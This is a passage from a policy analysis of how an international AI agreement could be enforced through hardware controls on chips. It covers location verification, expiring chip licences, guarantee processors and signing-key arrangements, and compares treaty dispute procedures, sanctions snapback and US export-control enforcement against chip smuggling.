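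The simplest restriction concerns where a chip may run. GPS is a poor basis for it, because the signal is unreliable inside data centres and can cost as little as $200 to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from an AI policy think tank. IAPS recommends timing messages between the chip and servers in known places, called landmarks. A later document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how this would work:

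1. The chip proves its identity with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in it.
2. Several landmarks each send it about 20 short messages and time the replies. They keep the shortest time, because congestion only adds delay.
3. Each landmark converts its time into a maximum distance, and the chip should be somewhere within all of those distances.
4. The landmarks repeat the test over hours or days before anyone treats a suspicious result as evidence.

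A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal go faster. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is in a permitted country, while a slow one might only mean a bad connection.

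IAPS estimates that such methods are accurate to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres. The later document cites tests that came within about 100 kilometres of the true location, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. That accuracy is enough to tell most countries apart but not neighbouring data centres. IAPS estimates that a system to detect smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the annual cost of four IAEA safeguards staff.

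A well-equipped adversary could still cheat. Landmarks estimate distances from ordinary internet speeds, so a private fibre line can make a chip seem closer than it is. An adversary that extracted the chip's key could also put the key in a decoy computer in a permitted country.

A chip can enforce a location limit by shutting down, or slowing its connections to other chips, when it cannot confirm where it is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that lock themselves if they are moved without authorisation, if they are tampered with or if their licence expires. It presents this as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and does not claim perfect security. Location locks would not stop a government from misusing chips in the country where they are authorised to be.

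### Licences that run out

A regulator has much more power if chips can't run without its permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design for this called offline licensing. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, has a serial number and grants a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.

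When the chip starts, it checks the licence's signature and confirms that the licence is for this chip and has a higher serial number than any it has used before. It records the serial number and counts down the licensed cycles as it works. At zero, it stops computing until it gets another licence. The owner can request licences by email and load them by hand, so the chip never needs an internet connection.

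Requiring a chip to receive new licences to keep running is more reliable than sending it a signal to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block a stop signal. Blocking a new licence would not help the owner, because the chip needs it to keep running.

Petrie estimated that engineers could write a robust version in about six months and install it on existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, though Petrie could not tell whether it has enough secure memory to record used licences. A version with stronger protection in the hardware would take two to four years. Nvidia did something similar in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining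 on some of its graphics cards. That was probably harder, because the cards had to detect what kind of work they were doing.

### How long a defiant government could keep going

Suppose the United States, China and a neutral international body each hold a signing key, and chips accept a licence signed by any two of them. Each licence grants 10^15 clock cycles, the number in Petrie's example. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use these up in 5.8 days.

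If a government with 100,000 H100s expelled inspectors just after its chips had loaded new licences, and at least two of the three key-holders refused to sign further licences, the chips would keep working for 5.8 days and then halt. By then they could have performed about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 50 times the MIRI draft's ban threshold but only 5% of the illustrative danger level of 10^27 FLOP. Reaching that level would take 117 days, or about 20 licences per chip.

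The government might therefore save up licences before it defies the regime. A licence in this design runs out through use and has no expiry date, so a saved one stays valid. Petrie suggests that regulators issue a new licence only after the chip has sent a signed report that it used the last one. Alternatively, the chip could put a fresh random number in each request and accept only a reply to that request, which would make it harder to collect licences in advance.

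Short licences also use up memory. To stop an owner from reusing a licence, the chip has to record each one permanently, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. At one bit per licence, a chip with 100 spare bits that should last five years would need licences of about 18 days each. The defiant government could then complete about 15% of the dangerous run before its chips stopped.

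The refusal would also disable those chips for every hospital, bank and university that uses them, because the design cannot distinguish between kinds of work. The key-holders would be reluctant to impose such a broad penalty for a minor breach.

### Limits on linking chips

A regime could leave chips running but prevent owners from combining them into large clusters. Under a "fixed set" mechanism, a chip would exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, identified by their keys, and would have a slow connection to everything else. Inspectors could enforce the same limit by checking cables, but the chips would keep enforcing it after the inspectors left. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on this mechanism alongside licensing.

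A small group of chips could still run existing models but would take far too long to complete a very large training run. The main way around the limit is to divide the work between groups. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a "mixture of experts", a system made of several networks that each handle some of the inputs. A developer could train each network on a separate group and combine them afterwards, and no chip would detect that its network was part of something larger. They expect the smaller parts to make a weaker system, and suggest setting limits low enough to allow for this. Developers could also be required to report their training runs, so that a regulator would notice many similar, simultaneous runs.

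### Sealed units that check the work

Petrie and colleagues propose an ambitious version of the secure processor beside each chip, called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this "guarantee processor", so the processor can both report and block work that breaks agreed rules.

To enforce a limit on training, the processor attaches a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. When chips combine their results, their processors add up the receipts. If one group of chips contributes 4 × 10^23 operations to a model and another contributes 5 × 10^23, the total is 9 × 10^23. If the limit were 10^24, the processors would block any step that took the total above that. Outsiders need to learn only that the model stayed below the limit.

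If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys. The circuit could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. It is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

A group of states can change the rules by signing firmware updates. In the proposal's example, an update is due every three months, and a chip that doesn't receive it stops working. That would be too slow against a large data centre, since 100,000 H100s could complete 78% of a 10^27 FLOP run in three months. Governments could shorten the interval in a crisis, but a chip would not receive the shorter interval until its next update.

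States could use the units only to verify claims, without giving the chips any power to block work. Alternatively, an owner could bind its own chips to a rule for a fixed period that it cannot cut short. Two rivals could each make this commitment on condition that the other did the same, and renew it well before it expired. This seems easier to accept than an outside authority with a permanent veto, but it wouldn't constrain a government that let its commitment lapse.

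No such unit can enforce every rule. For example, searching a program for security flaws takes the same computation whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and high security to take several years. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also consider adding hardware to existing chips and using a server's network card as the guarantee processor. Locks, seals and cameras could protect the first such systems.

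### What non-renewal replaces

Refusing to renew the licences of 100,000 chips would disable them without anyone on site. Seizing them would require officials to enter the site and remove about 12,500 eight-chip servers, by force if the host resisted.

Issuing the licences would also take little labour. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would need about 1.3 billion six-day licences a year, or 40 a second. Ordinary computers could sign that many automatically, but people would still have to decide whose licences to withhold.

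The regime would need staff and money elsewhere, starting with the factories. Foreign inspectors would have to monitor production of the security parts, and laboratories would have to take apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden weaknesses. Staff whom rival governments trusted would have to manage the signing keys at guarded sites in several countries.

Inspectors would also have to check random samples of chips for tampering, which works only if the tampering leaves visible marks. If 1% of a country's chips had been altered, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At the rate Shavit assumed, 30 inspectors could do that many checks in each of 50 countries twice a year. If 10,000 of a country's five million chips had been altered, inspectors would need to check about 1,500 for the same chance of finding one.

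### Getting around the restrictions

Millions of chips are already in use without any of these restrictions. A firmware update can add licensing to some of them, but a government planning to break the agreement would not install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of keeping a warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. This would work on companies that want to keep buying chips, but it would not help much against a state that already has enough. Inspectors would have to find that state's old chips and guard them until they wore out.

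Chips that a state makes for itself are a longer-lasting problem. Petrie and colleagues accept that a country with its own chip plants could leave gradually by producing chips without the restrictions. They reply that monitoring the plants would expose this early, and they use a simple model to test whether leaving would pay. It suggests that the agreement is stable if:

- leaving early gives a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race,
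- racing carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and
- winning is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement.

If losing is worth nothing, leaving at those limits has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01, compared with 1 for staying. A government that valued victory at twice the agreement would expect 1.35 and leave. Whether a government leaves therefore depends on beliefs that no inspector can check.

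A state with time and good laboratories could also attack the chips physically. On existing chips, its engineers might tamper with the wires that carry the cycle count or reset the memory that records used licences. Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. If ten laboratories could each unlock one chip a day, they would need 39 days to unlock the roughly 390 H100s that can complete a 10^24 FLOP run in a month, but 27 years to unlock 100,000. Physical protection is therefore much better at preventing a very large run than at enforcing the MIRI draft's low threshold.

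A software flaw is more dangerous because it may unlock every chip at once. Chips can refuse to load firmware older than their current version, which stops owners from going back to a release that doesn't require a license. But if the current release has a flaw, an owner can exploit it indefinitely by never installing the fix. Petrie recommends independent testing and rewards for researchers who report flaws privately. Requiring regular updates for a chip to keep working would also limit how long a flaw remained useful, unless the attacker used the flaw to disable that requirement.

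### Who holds the keys

Anyone who steals a regulator's signing key can forge licences. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of them. The number of signatures required also determines who can shut down other countries' chips.

| Signatures a licence needs | Who can block all licences | Keys a thief needs to forge one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States | The United States | 1 |
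| Either the United States or China | Only both together | 1 |
| Both the United States and China | Either one | 2 |
| Any two of the United States, China and a neutral body | Any two | 2 |
| Any six of nine states | Any four | 6 |

If either country's signature is enough, each can license its own violations. If both must sign, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, though refusing every licence would shut down its own chips too. The two-of-three rule looks best for a coalition led by these rivals. Neither could keep its own chips running alone or stop the other's without persuading the neutral body. Both governments would have to trust that body, and each would have a strong reason to infiltrate it.

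Someone who stole the manufacturer's key, or bribed an employee, could sign firmware that ignores licences. Splitting the regulators' keys does not prevent this, so new firmware should also need signatures from several states.

An attacker could cause a mass shutdown without stealing any key, by disabling the computers that issue licences. Owners could keep spare licences, but a government could use them to defy the regime. Five spare licences would cover an outage of about a month, but they would also let the defiant government in the earlier example run its 100,000 chips for 35 days, enough to complete 30% of the dangerous run.

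Petrie and colleagues suggest basic rights that no key-holder could withdraw. Without a current licence, a chip could still work in a small cluster or run specific programs that the authorities had approved as safe. Hospitals could keep using an approved model while large training runs stopped. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in these permanent rules, because owners who benefited from the mistake could refuse the update.

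### The dispute over tracking and kill switches

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop advanced chips from reaching China illegally. According to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the original version would have required chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

That summer, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this. About a week later, in August, it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in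 GPUs* reported that the company issued the statement in English and Chinese and called such controls a gift to hackers.

Nvidia's objection to a central control that could disable chips worldwide is reasonable, and it is strongest against a secret control held by one government. A published design with keys divided among several parties would be less dangerous, but attackers would still have a strong reason to try to break in. China's questioning of Nvidia also shows how hard it would be to persuade Beijing to accept American chips that openly included a shutdown mechanism.

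Nvidia has since made much more progress on verifying chips' location than on shutting them down. By December 2025 it had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

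On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Even if all were frontier AI chips, they would be only about 0.5% of the world's total. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) found no start date for the requirement and no stated consequence for companies that refuse. The tool only reads data from the machines, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* notes, so it cannot block forbidden work.

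The Chip Security Act became less strict as it moved through Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an owner who can predict an audit could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to guard against this.

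Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The bill would require a way to track chips or check inventories. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or a geofence, a lock that disables a chip outside a permitted area. If that clause survives, exported chips may have to report their location, but American law will not require them to stop working.

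## From alarm to penalty: who decides and how fast

A chip that only reports a violation leaves the response to governments. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", when most of the debate was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that a government thinking of cheating also considers what would happen if it were caught. Even near-certain detection won't deter it if it expects to talk other governments out of responding, or to evade or tolerate the response.

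Iklé doubted that the response to a detected violation would have much effect. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts 2001), Iklé thought that the world public forgot violations too quickly and that sanctions would worry cautious violators more than reckless ones. The injured country might also be unwilling to risk its other policies over something already done. Iklé's earlier study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), distinguishes military responses that restore the situation that would exist without a treaty from those that go further. If the response only restores that situation, a violator has little to lose, because it gains an advantage if undetected and only loses that advantage if caught. Iklé therefore wanted injured countries to be ready to arm beyond what restoration required, despite the expense and the risk of a faster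 arms race.

For AI, restoration would mean that the other parties resume training. A government content to race loses almost nothing from this, so the penalty S in the deterrence condition is close to zero and even certain detection does not deter it. It also keeps its head start. A government that joined because it fears the race would lose a lot, but the others presumably also fear it and might not carry out the threat. Racing harder than before, the equivalent of Iklé's tougher response, is an even less believable threat from states that think the winner could lose control of its own system. An AI regime therefore needs penalties other than more AI development.

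Research on verifying AI agreements mostly doesn't cover how an alarm would lead to a penalty. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave out the institution that would settle disputes and penalise violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible responses to a violation, including withdrawing security guarantees or a share in AI's benefits, but leaves open what the parties should do about a serious one.

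Looking back after forty years, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. One reason was that many violations threatened only some of a treaty's members. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Allies also distrusted American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to substantiate its claims about Soviet chemical and biological weapons. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to act on it. Uneven interest would be less of a problem for AI if governments came to believe, as MIRI does, that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. Distrust of evidence could be a worse problem, since much of the evidence would be technical or secret.

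### The procedure in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets out what happens after one government suspects another:

1. The accuser notifies the accused government, the Director-General and the Executive Council.
2. The accused acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and gives an explanation within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days for an explanation.
3. If this does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council. The Council can ask the technical body for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection, for which the accused must give access within 24 hours.
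4. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

None of this is fast enough to prevent a breach of the 10^24 FLOP ban, since a data centre with 100,000 H100s passes that threshold in under three hours. It could still be fast enough to stop the data centre before it reaches the illustrative danger level of 10^27 FLOP. After five days for an explanation and one for access, the data centre would be only 5% of the way to that level, though a site with a million H100s would be halfway there.

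The third step is the bigger risk because the draft sets no deadline for the Council to reach a finding. An accused government could send a vague explanation on the fifth day, offer more documents the next week and then ask for another technical session. If the Council took another 30 days after the first six, the site with 100,000 chips would be 31% of the way to the danger level, and the larger site would have passed it weeks earlier. Scher and colleagues hope their timetable is short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before acting alone, but governments have little reason to wait if the ruling has no deadline.

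The draft allows faster action on declared training runs. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, although either Council member can veto the order. A run in the monitored band cannot start if either the American or the Chinese inspectors refuse. For penalties, however, a single refusal prevents enforcement.

### When the accused has a vote

Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block any challenge inspection, finding or call for sanctions against itself.

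The other country could then use a separate article that lets any party with credible evidence take Protective Actions as a last resort without the Council's approval. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the country that took it could veto a finding that it had gone too far. The formal procedure therefore leaves the United States and China each to act on its own judgement.

In a Council of two, taking away the accused's vote would leave the accuser as the only judge, but it could work in a larger Council. With nine members, a finding might require the votes of six of the eight others, so that neither the accused nor the accuser could settle the matter alone. However, the United States and China would give up the veto that made the agreement acceptable to them.

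The UN Security Council has the same weakness. Sanctions need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members, which include the United States and China. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to try before Protective Actions, but such an appeal could do nothing against either of the draft's two leading members.

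No state has a veto within the Chemical Weapons Convention's own organisation, whose 41-member Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The Executive Council can refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council, whose permanent members have a veto. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical attacks that international investigators had attributed to its forces. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after further attacks that investigators attributed to its air force. An AI developer could carry out a violation in far less time.

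The convention's rule for challenge inspections would be worth copying. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Stopping an inspection therefore takes 31 votes, whereas one is enough under the MIRI draft. The rule is untested, because no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025.

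### Penalties that stand unless a vote stops them

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal applied a similar idea to sanctions. The UN lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, but a "snapback" rule allowed them to be restored. A participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not use a veto to stop the sanctions returning.

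Britain, France and Germany used the snapback rule in August 2025. The Security Council failed to agree on continued relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. The penalty took legal effect on schedule, but compliance has been weak. Russia and China say that the three countries had lost the right to trigger snapback because of their own violations, and that the sanctions ended permanently in October 2025, when the resolution behind the deal was due to expire.

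Russia and China have also kept the UN from monitoring the sanctions. By September 2026 the sanctions committee still had no chair and could not work, and the two countries had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. The next day Russia and China opposed a push to revive the committee (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later they vetoed a one-year extension for the panel, although eleven of the Council's fifteen members supported it.

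Iran has not returned to compliance either. In September 2026, UN inspectors still could not verify its stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The bombing of its nuclear sites came before snapback and a longer war followed it, so this is a poor test of whether automatic sanctions change behaviour. The case is more useful for judging the legal mechanism, because only the return of the sanctions was automatic, and the chair, the experts and their mandate all needed fresh agreement. An AI agreement could avoid this by appointing its experts in advance and keeping them in place for as long as the penalty lasts, but it still could not make an unwilling state apply the sanctions.

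The European Union's budget rules are a second case. Euro countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. In 2003, finance ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany, which had both broken the limit. In 2011, the EU reversed the voting rule, so a fine proposed by the European Commission now stands unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. The accused country has no vote.

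The first serious test came in 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. Spain faced a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion. Both governments asked for leniency, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers did not overrule it. Economic growth helped bring both deficits below 3% of GDP by 2018. By 2025, no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit. The reverse vote made a proposed fine hard to block, but it also put pressure on the Commission, which could avoid a confrontation by not proposing a fine.

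The EU has, however, fined countries for misreporting. In 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misstated its spending. It is easier to settle whether a government reported a false figure than whether it tried hard enough to cut its deficit. Similarly, for AI, a false chip register may be a better basis for an automatic penalty than a disputed judgment about a training run's purpose.

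### Letting monitoring data trigger the penalty

Snapback and the EU rules both need someone to make an accusation. A regime could remove that step by linking penalties directly to monitoring data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests revoking the licences that chips need to run, making chips deactivate themselves when they reach a computation cap, or restricting trade with those who break the limits.

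This would address Iklé's worry about political will, because a violator could not talk anyone out of responding. It would also fix the tolerable level of doubt before anyone knew who would be accused. Governments would still have to agree on the number, and that would be as much a political judgement as it was in the test-ban talks that Daley describes.

The main objection is error. Let P be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that an immediate penalty prevents compared with waiting for people to check, and C the cost of penalising an innocent party. An automatic penalty is worthwhile when

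P × H > (1 − P) × C

In the earlier example of 10,000 monitored sites, 9 of 3,659 alarms were real, so H would have to be more than 400 times C. If a visit by inspectors raised P to 90%, H would only have to be more than a ninth of C.

A short pause can pass the stricter test. If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were spread evenly over the 10,000 sites and lasted five years each, pausing a site for a day would waste about $33,000 of chip time. Doing so after each of the 3,650 false alarms would cost around $120 million a year, not counting the disruption to customers. That is much less than the €1 billion estimated earlier for inspecting only 1,000 sites. Trade sanctions on a whole country would cost far more per mistake, and imposing them by mistake 3,650 times a year would destroy the agreement.

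Governments and companies would also try to manipulate the data. A rival could forge readings to shut down a competitor's data centre. An operator that knew the trigger could stay just below it. If the alarm went off at a 10% gap between the power a site used and the power its declared jobs needed, the operator could keep the gap at 9%. A guilty government could blame hackers for any incriminating reading, and the dispute would then be about whether the sensor had been hacked.

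Automatic penalties also give governments less to bargain with. A government that has caught a violator may want to offer to delay the penalty in return for access to a suspected site. Snapback allowed this for a time, because the three European countries could choose when to start the process. But that power was due to expire in October 2025, so they eventually had to use it or let it lapse. A trigger based on data would remove the choice unless the treaty let the accusers suspend the penalty.

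### Automatic first steps and votes on severe ones

An American case from 2026 shows the damage a fast penalty can do when no milder one is available. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. The company shut both down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned only on 30 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that the order came within about a day of Amazon researchers reportedly finding a way around the models' safeguards. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the finding. Rasser wants a review agency, set up by law, with proportionate emergency powers.

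An international regime could also set the speed of each measure by how much harm a mistake would do. The illustrative design below uses the MIRI draft's deadlines and assumes chips that need regular licences.

| Trigger | Measure | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings do not match declared jobs | Request for an explanation and a camera check | Automatic |
| No adequate explanation after 36 hours | New licences last one day; inspectors demand access | Technical staff |
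| No access 24 hours later | No new licences for the site; no chip exports to its operator | Automatic, unless two-thirds of members other than the accused object |
| Inspectors confirm a serious breach, or the site stays closed | Surrender of chips, wider sanctions | Two-thirds of members other than the accused |
| The project continues and is becoming dangerous | Sabotage or force | A separate vote |

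Suppose the data centre with 100,000 H100s loaded fresh six-day licences just before the first 36 hours ran out. Its chips would stop at most 7.5 days after the alarm without anyone having to win a vote, and by then they would have completed 6% of the dangerous run. A 30-day snapback would let them complete 26%. If the alarm turned out to be false, staff could issue new licences the same day.

The first three measures are easy to automate because they mostly consist of withholding something, as when key-holders do not sign a licence or exporters do not ship chips. The UN sanctions on Iran were harder to enforce because each state had to act against its own trade.

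Temporary measures also need a rule for how they end. The MIRI draft's thirty-day limit on the Director-General's emergency changes is a sensible check on one official's power, but if it applied to penalties, an accused Council member could wait for them to expire. Keeping a penalty in place until members voted to lift it would prevent this, but a political quarrel might then leave an innocent operator shut down. One compromise is to end the penalty automatically once inspectors have had full access and found nothing.

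This design does much less against a state whose chips need no licences. Withholding exports would not stop it from using the chips it already has, so the other members would soon have to turn to the steps that need a vote. A deadline would help here too. If the Council had not ruled within, say, seven days of a refused inspection, the treaty could treat the refusal as a violation, and members would then decide only how to respond.

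## Export controls and sanctions

Withholding chips works only against a state that cannot get them elsewhere. The US export controls on advanced AI chips, in force since October 2022, are the largest test of whether governments can cut off the supply. They require a licence to sell the chips to China, and they cover many chips made abroad because the factories use American technology. Like the determined state that enforcers of an AI agreement would face, China has plenty of money, a large technology industry and strong reasons to get the chips anyway.

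### The enforcing agency

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who runs the bureau, told Congress that its enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for more than twice as many people.

| BIS enforcement unit | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
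| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The unit has about a third as many positions as the IAEA's safeguards department, and it polices every other controlled product as well as chips. The whole bureau, which also handles licensing, has a 2026 budget of $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The bureau has grown slowly, from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

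Fewer than 200 of the enforcement staff are special agents, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState that relays reports by The Atlantic and CBS. Former officials said that three or four agents at a time had been guarding the Commerce Secretary, and that up to 50 skilled employees had left the department in 18 months. The department confirmed the guard duty and said it was a temporary response to threats.

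BIS now penalizes the companies it can reach much more heavily, and its fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler's list of the largest recent cases includes a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, and a $95 million penalty for Cadence, which sells chip-design software. BIS can reach such companies because they have assets in the United States and want to keep trading, whereas a smuggler's front company can close after one shipment.

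### How many chips get through

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers only 2024. It gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a best guess of 140,000. The ranges are wide because analysts can't count smuggled chips directly and have to rely on indirect evidence such as press reports and court papers.

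Epoch estimates that between 1.4% and 8% of the world's frontier AI chips have been smuggled into China. Export controls have probably limited China's computing power, but they have not kept it below what a single dangerous project might need. At the low end of the estimate, 290,000 chips working together could reach the illustrative danger level of 10^27 FLOP in 40 days. The smuggled chips presumably belong to many different owners, so the Chinese government would first have to gather or link them.

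Prosecutors have brought several large cases:

- Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, which may have contained Nvidia chips.
- The US Justice Department charged four people in November 2025 over exports that included 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip.
- In December 2025 it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.
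- Kessler reports an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia.

If the last scheme moved $2 billion worth of servers and each chip cost $30,000, the four cases would involve at most about 85,000 chips, or 5% to 30% of Epoch's estimate, depending on which end of its range is used. A 5% to 30% chance of being caught might deter a trader who risks years in prison. It would do little to deter a government that uses traders as middlemen, because the government keeps any chips that arrive and only the middlemen go to prison.

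The bureau can also be slow to act on a suspicion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia, is accused of passing Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to sell to them, which they are unlikely to get. The Treasury Secretary said other agencies had wanted the listing for months, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*.

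The listing came 18 months after the request for records. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP run four times. An AI regime would need to be able to stop shipments on suspicion, as Nvidia did, and determine guilt afterwards. Nvidia has since expanded its compliance work (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*), but a regime that depends on sellers to police their customers would require them to turn away revenue.

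### Renting chips in other countries

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could legally rent one in a third country. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how companies did this through data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026.

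Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units (990 × 16), so the limit is roughly 750 H100s.

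A customer just below the limit could perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's ban threshold, in 16 days, but would need 43 years to reach 10^27. The rule is therefore a reasonable barrier to very large training runs, but it is far too loose to enforce the MIRI draft, which limits unmonitored clusters to 16 chips. A company could also try to rent just under the limit from each of several providers. The rule counts linked data centres together, but this works only if someone notices the link.

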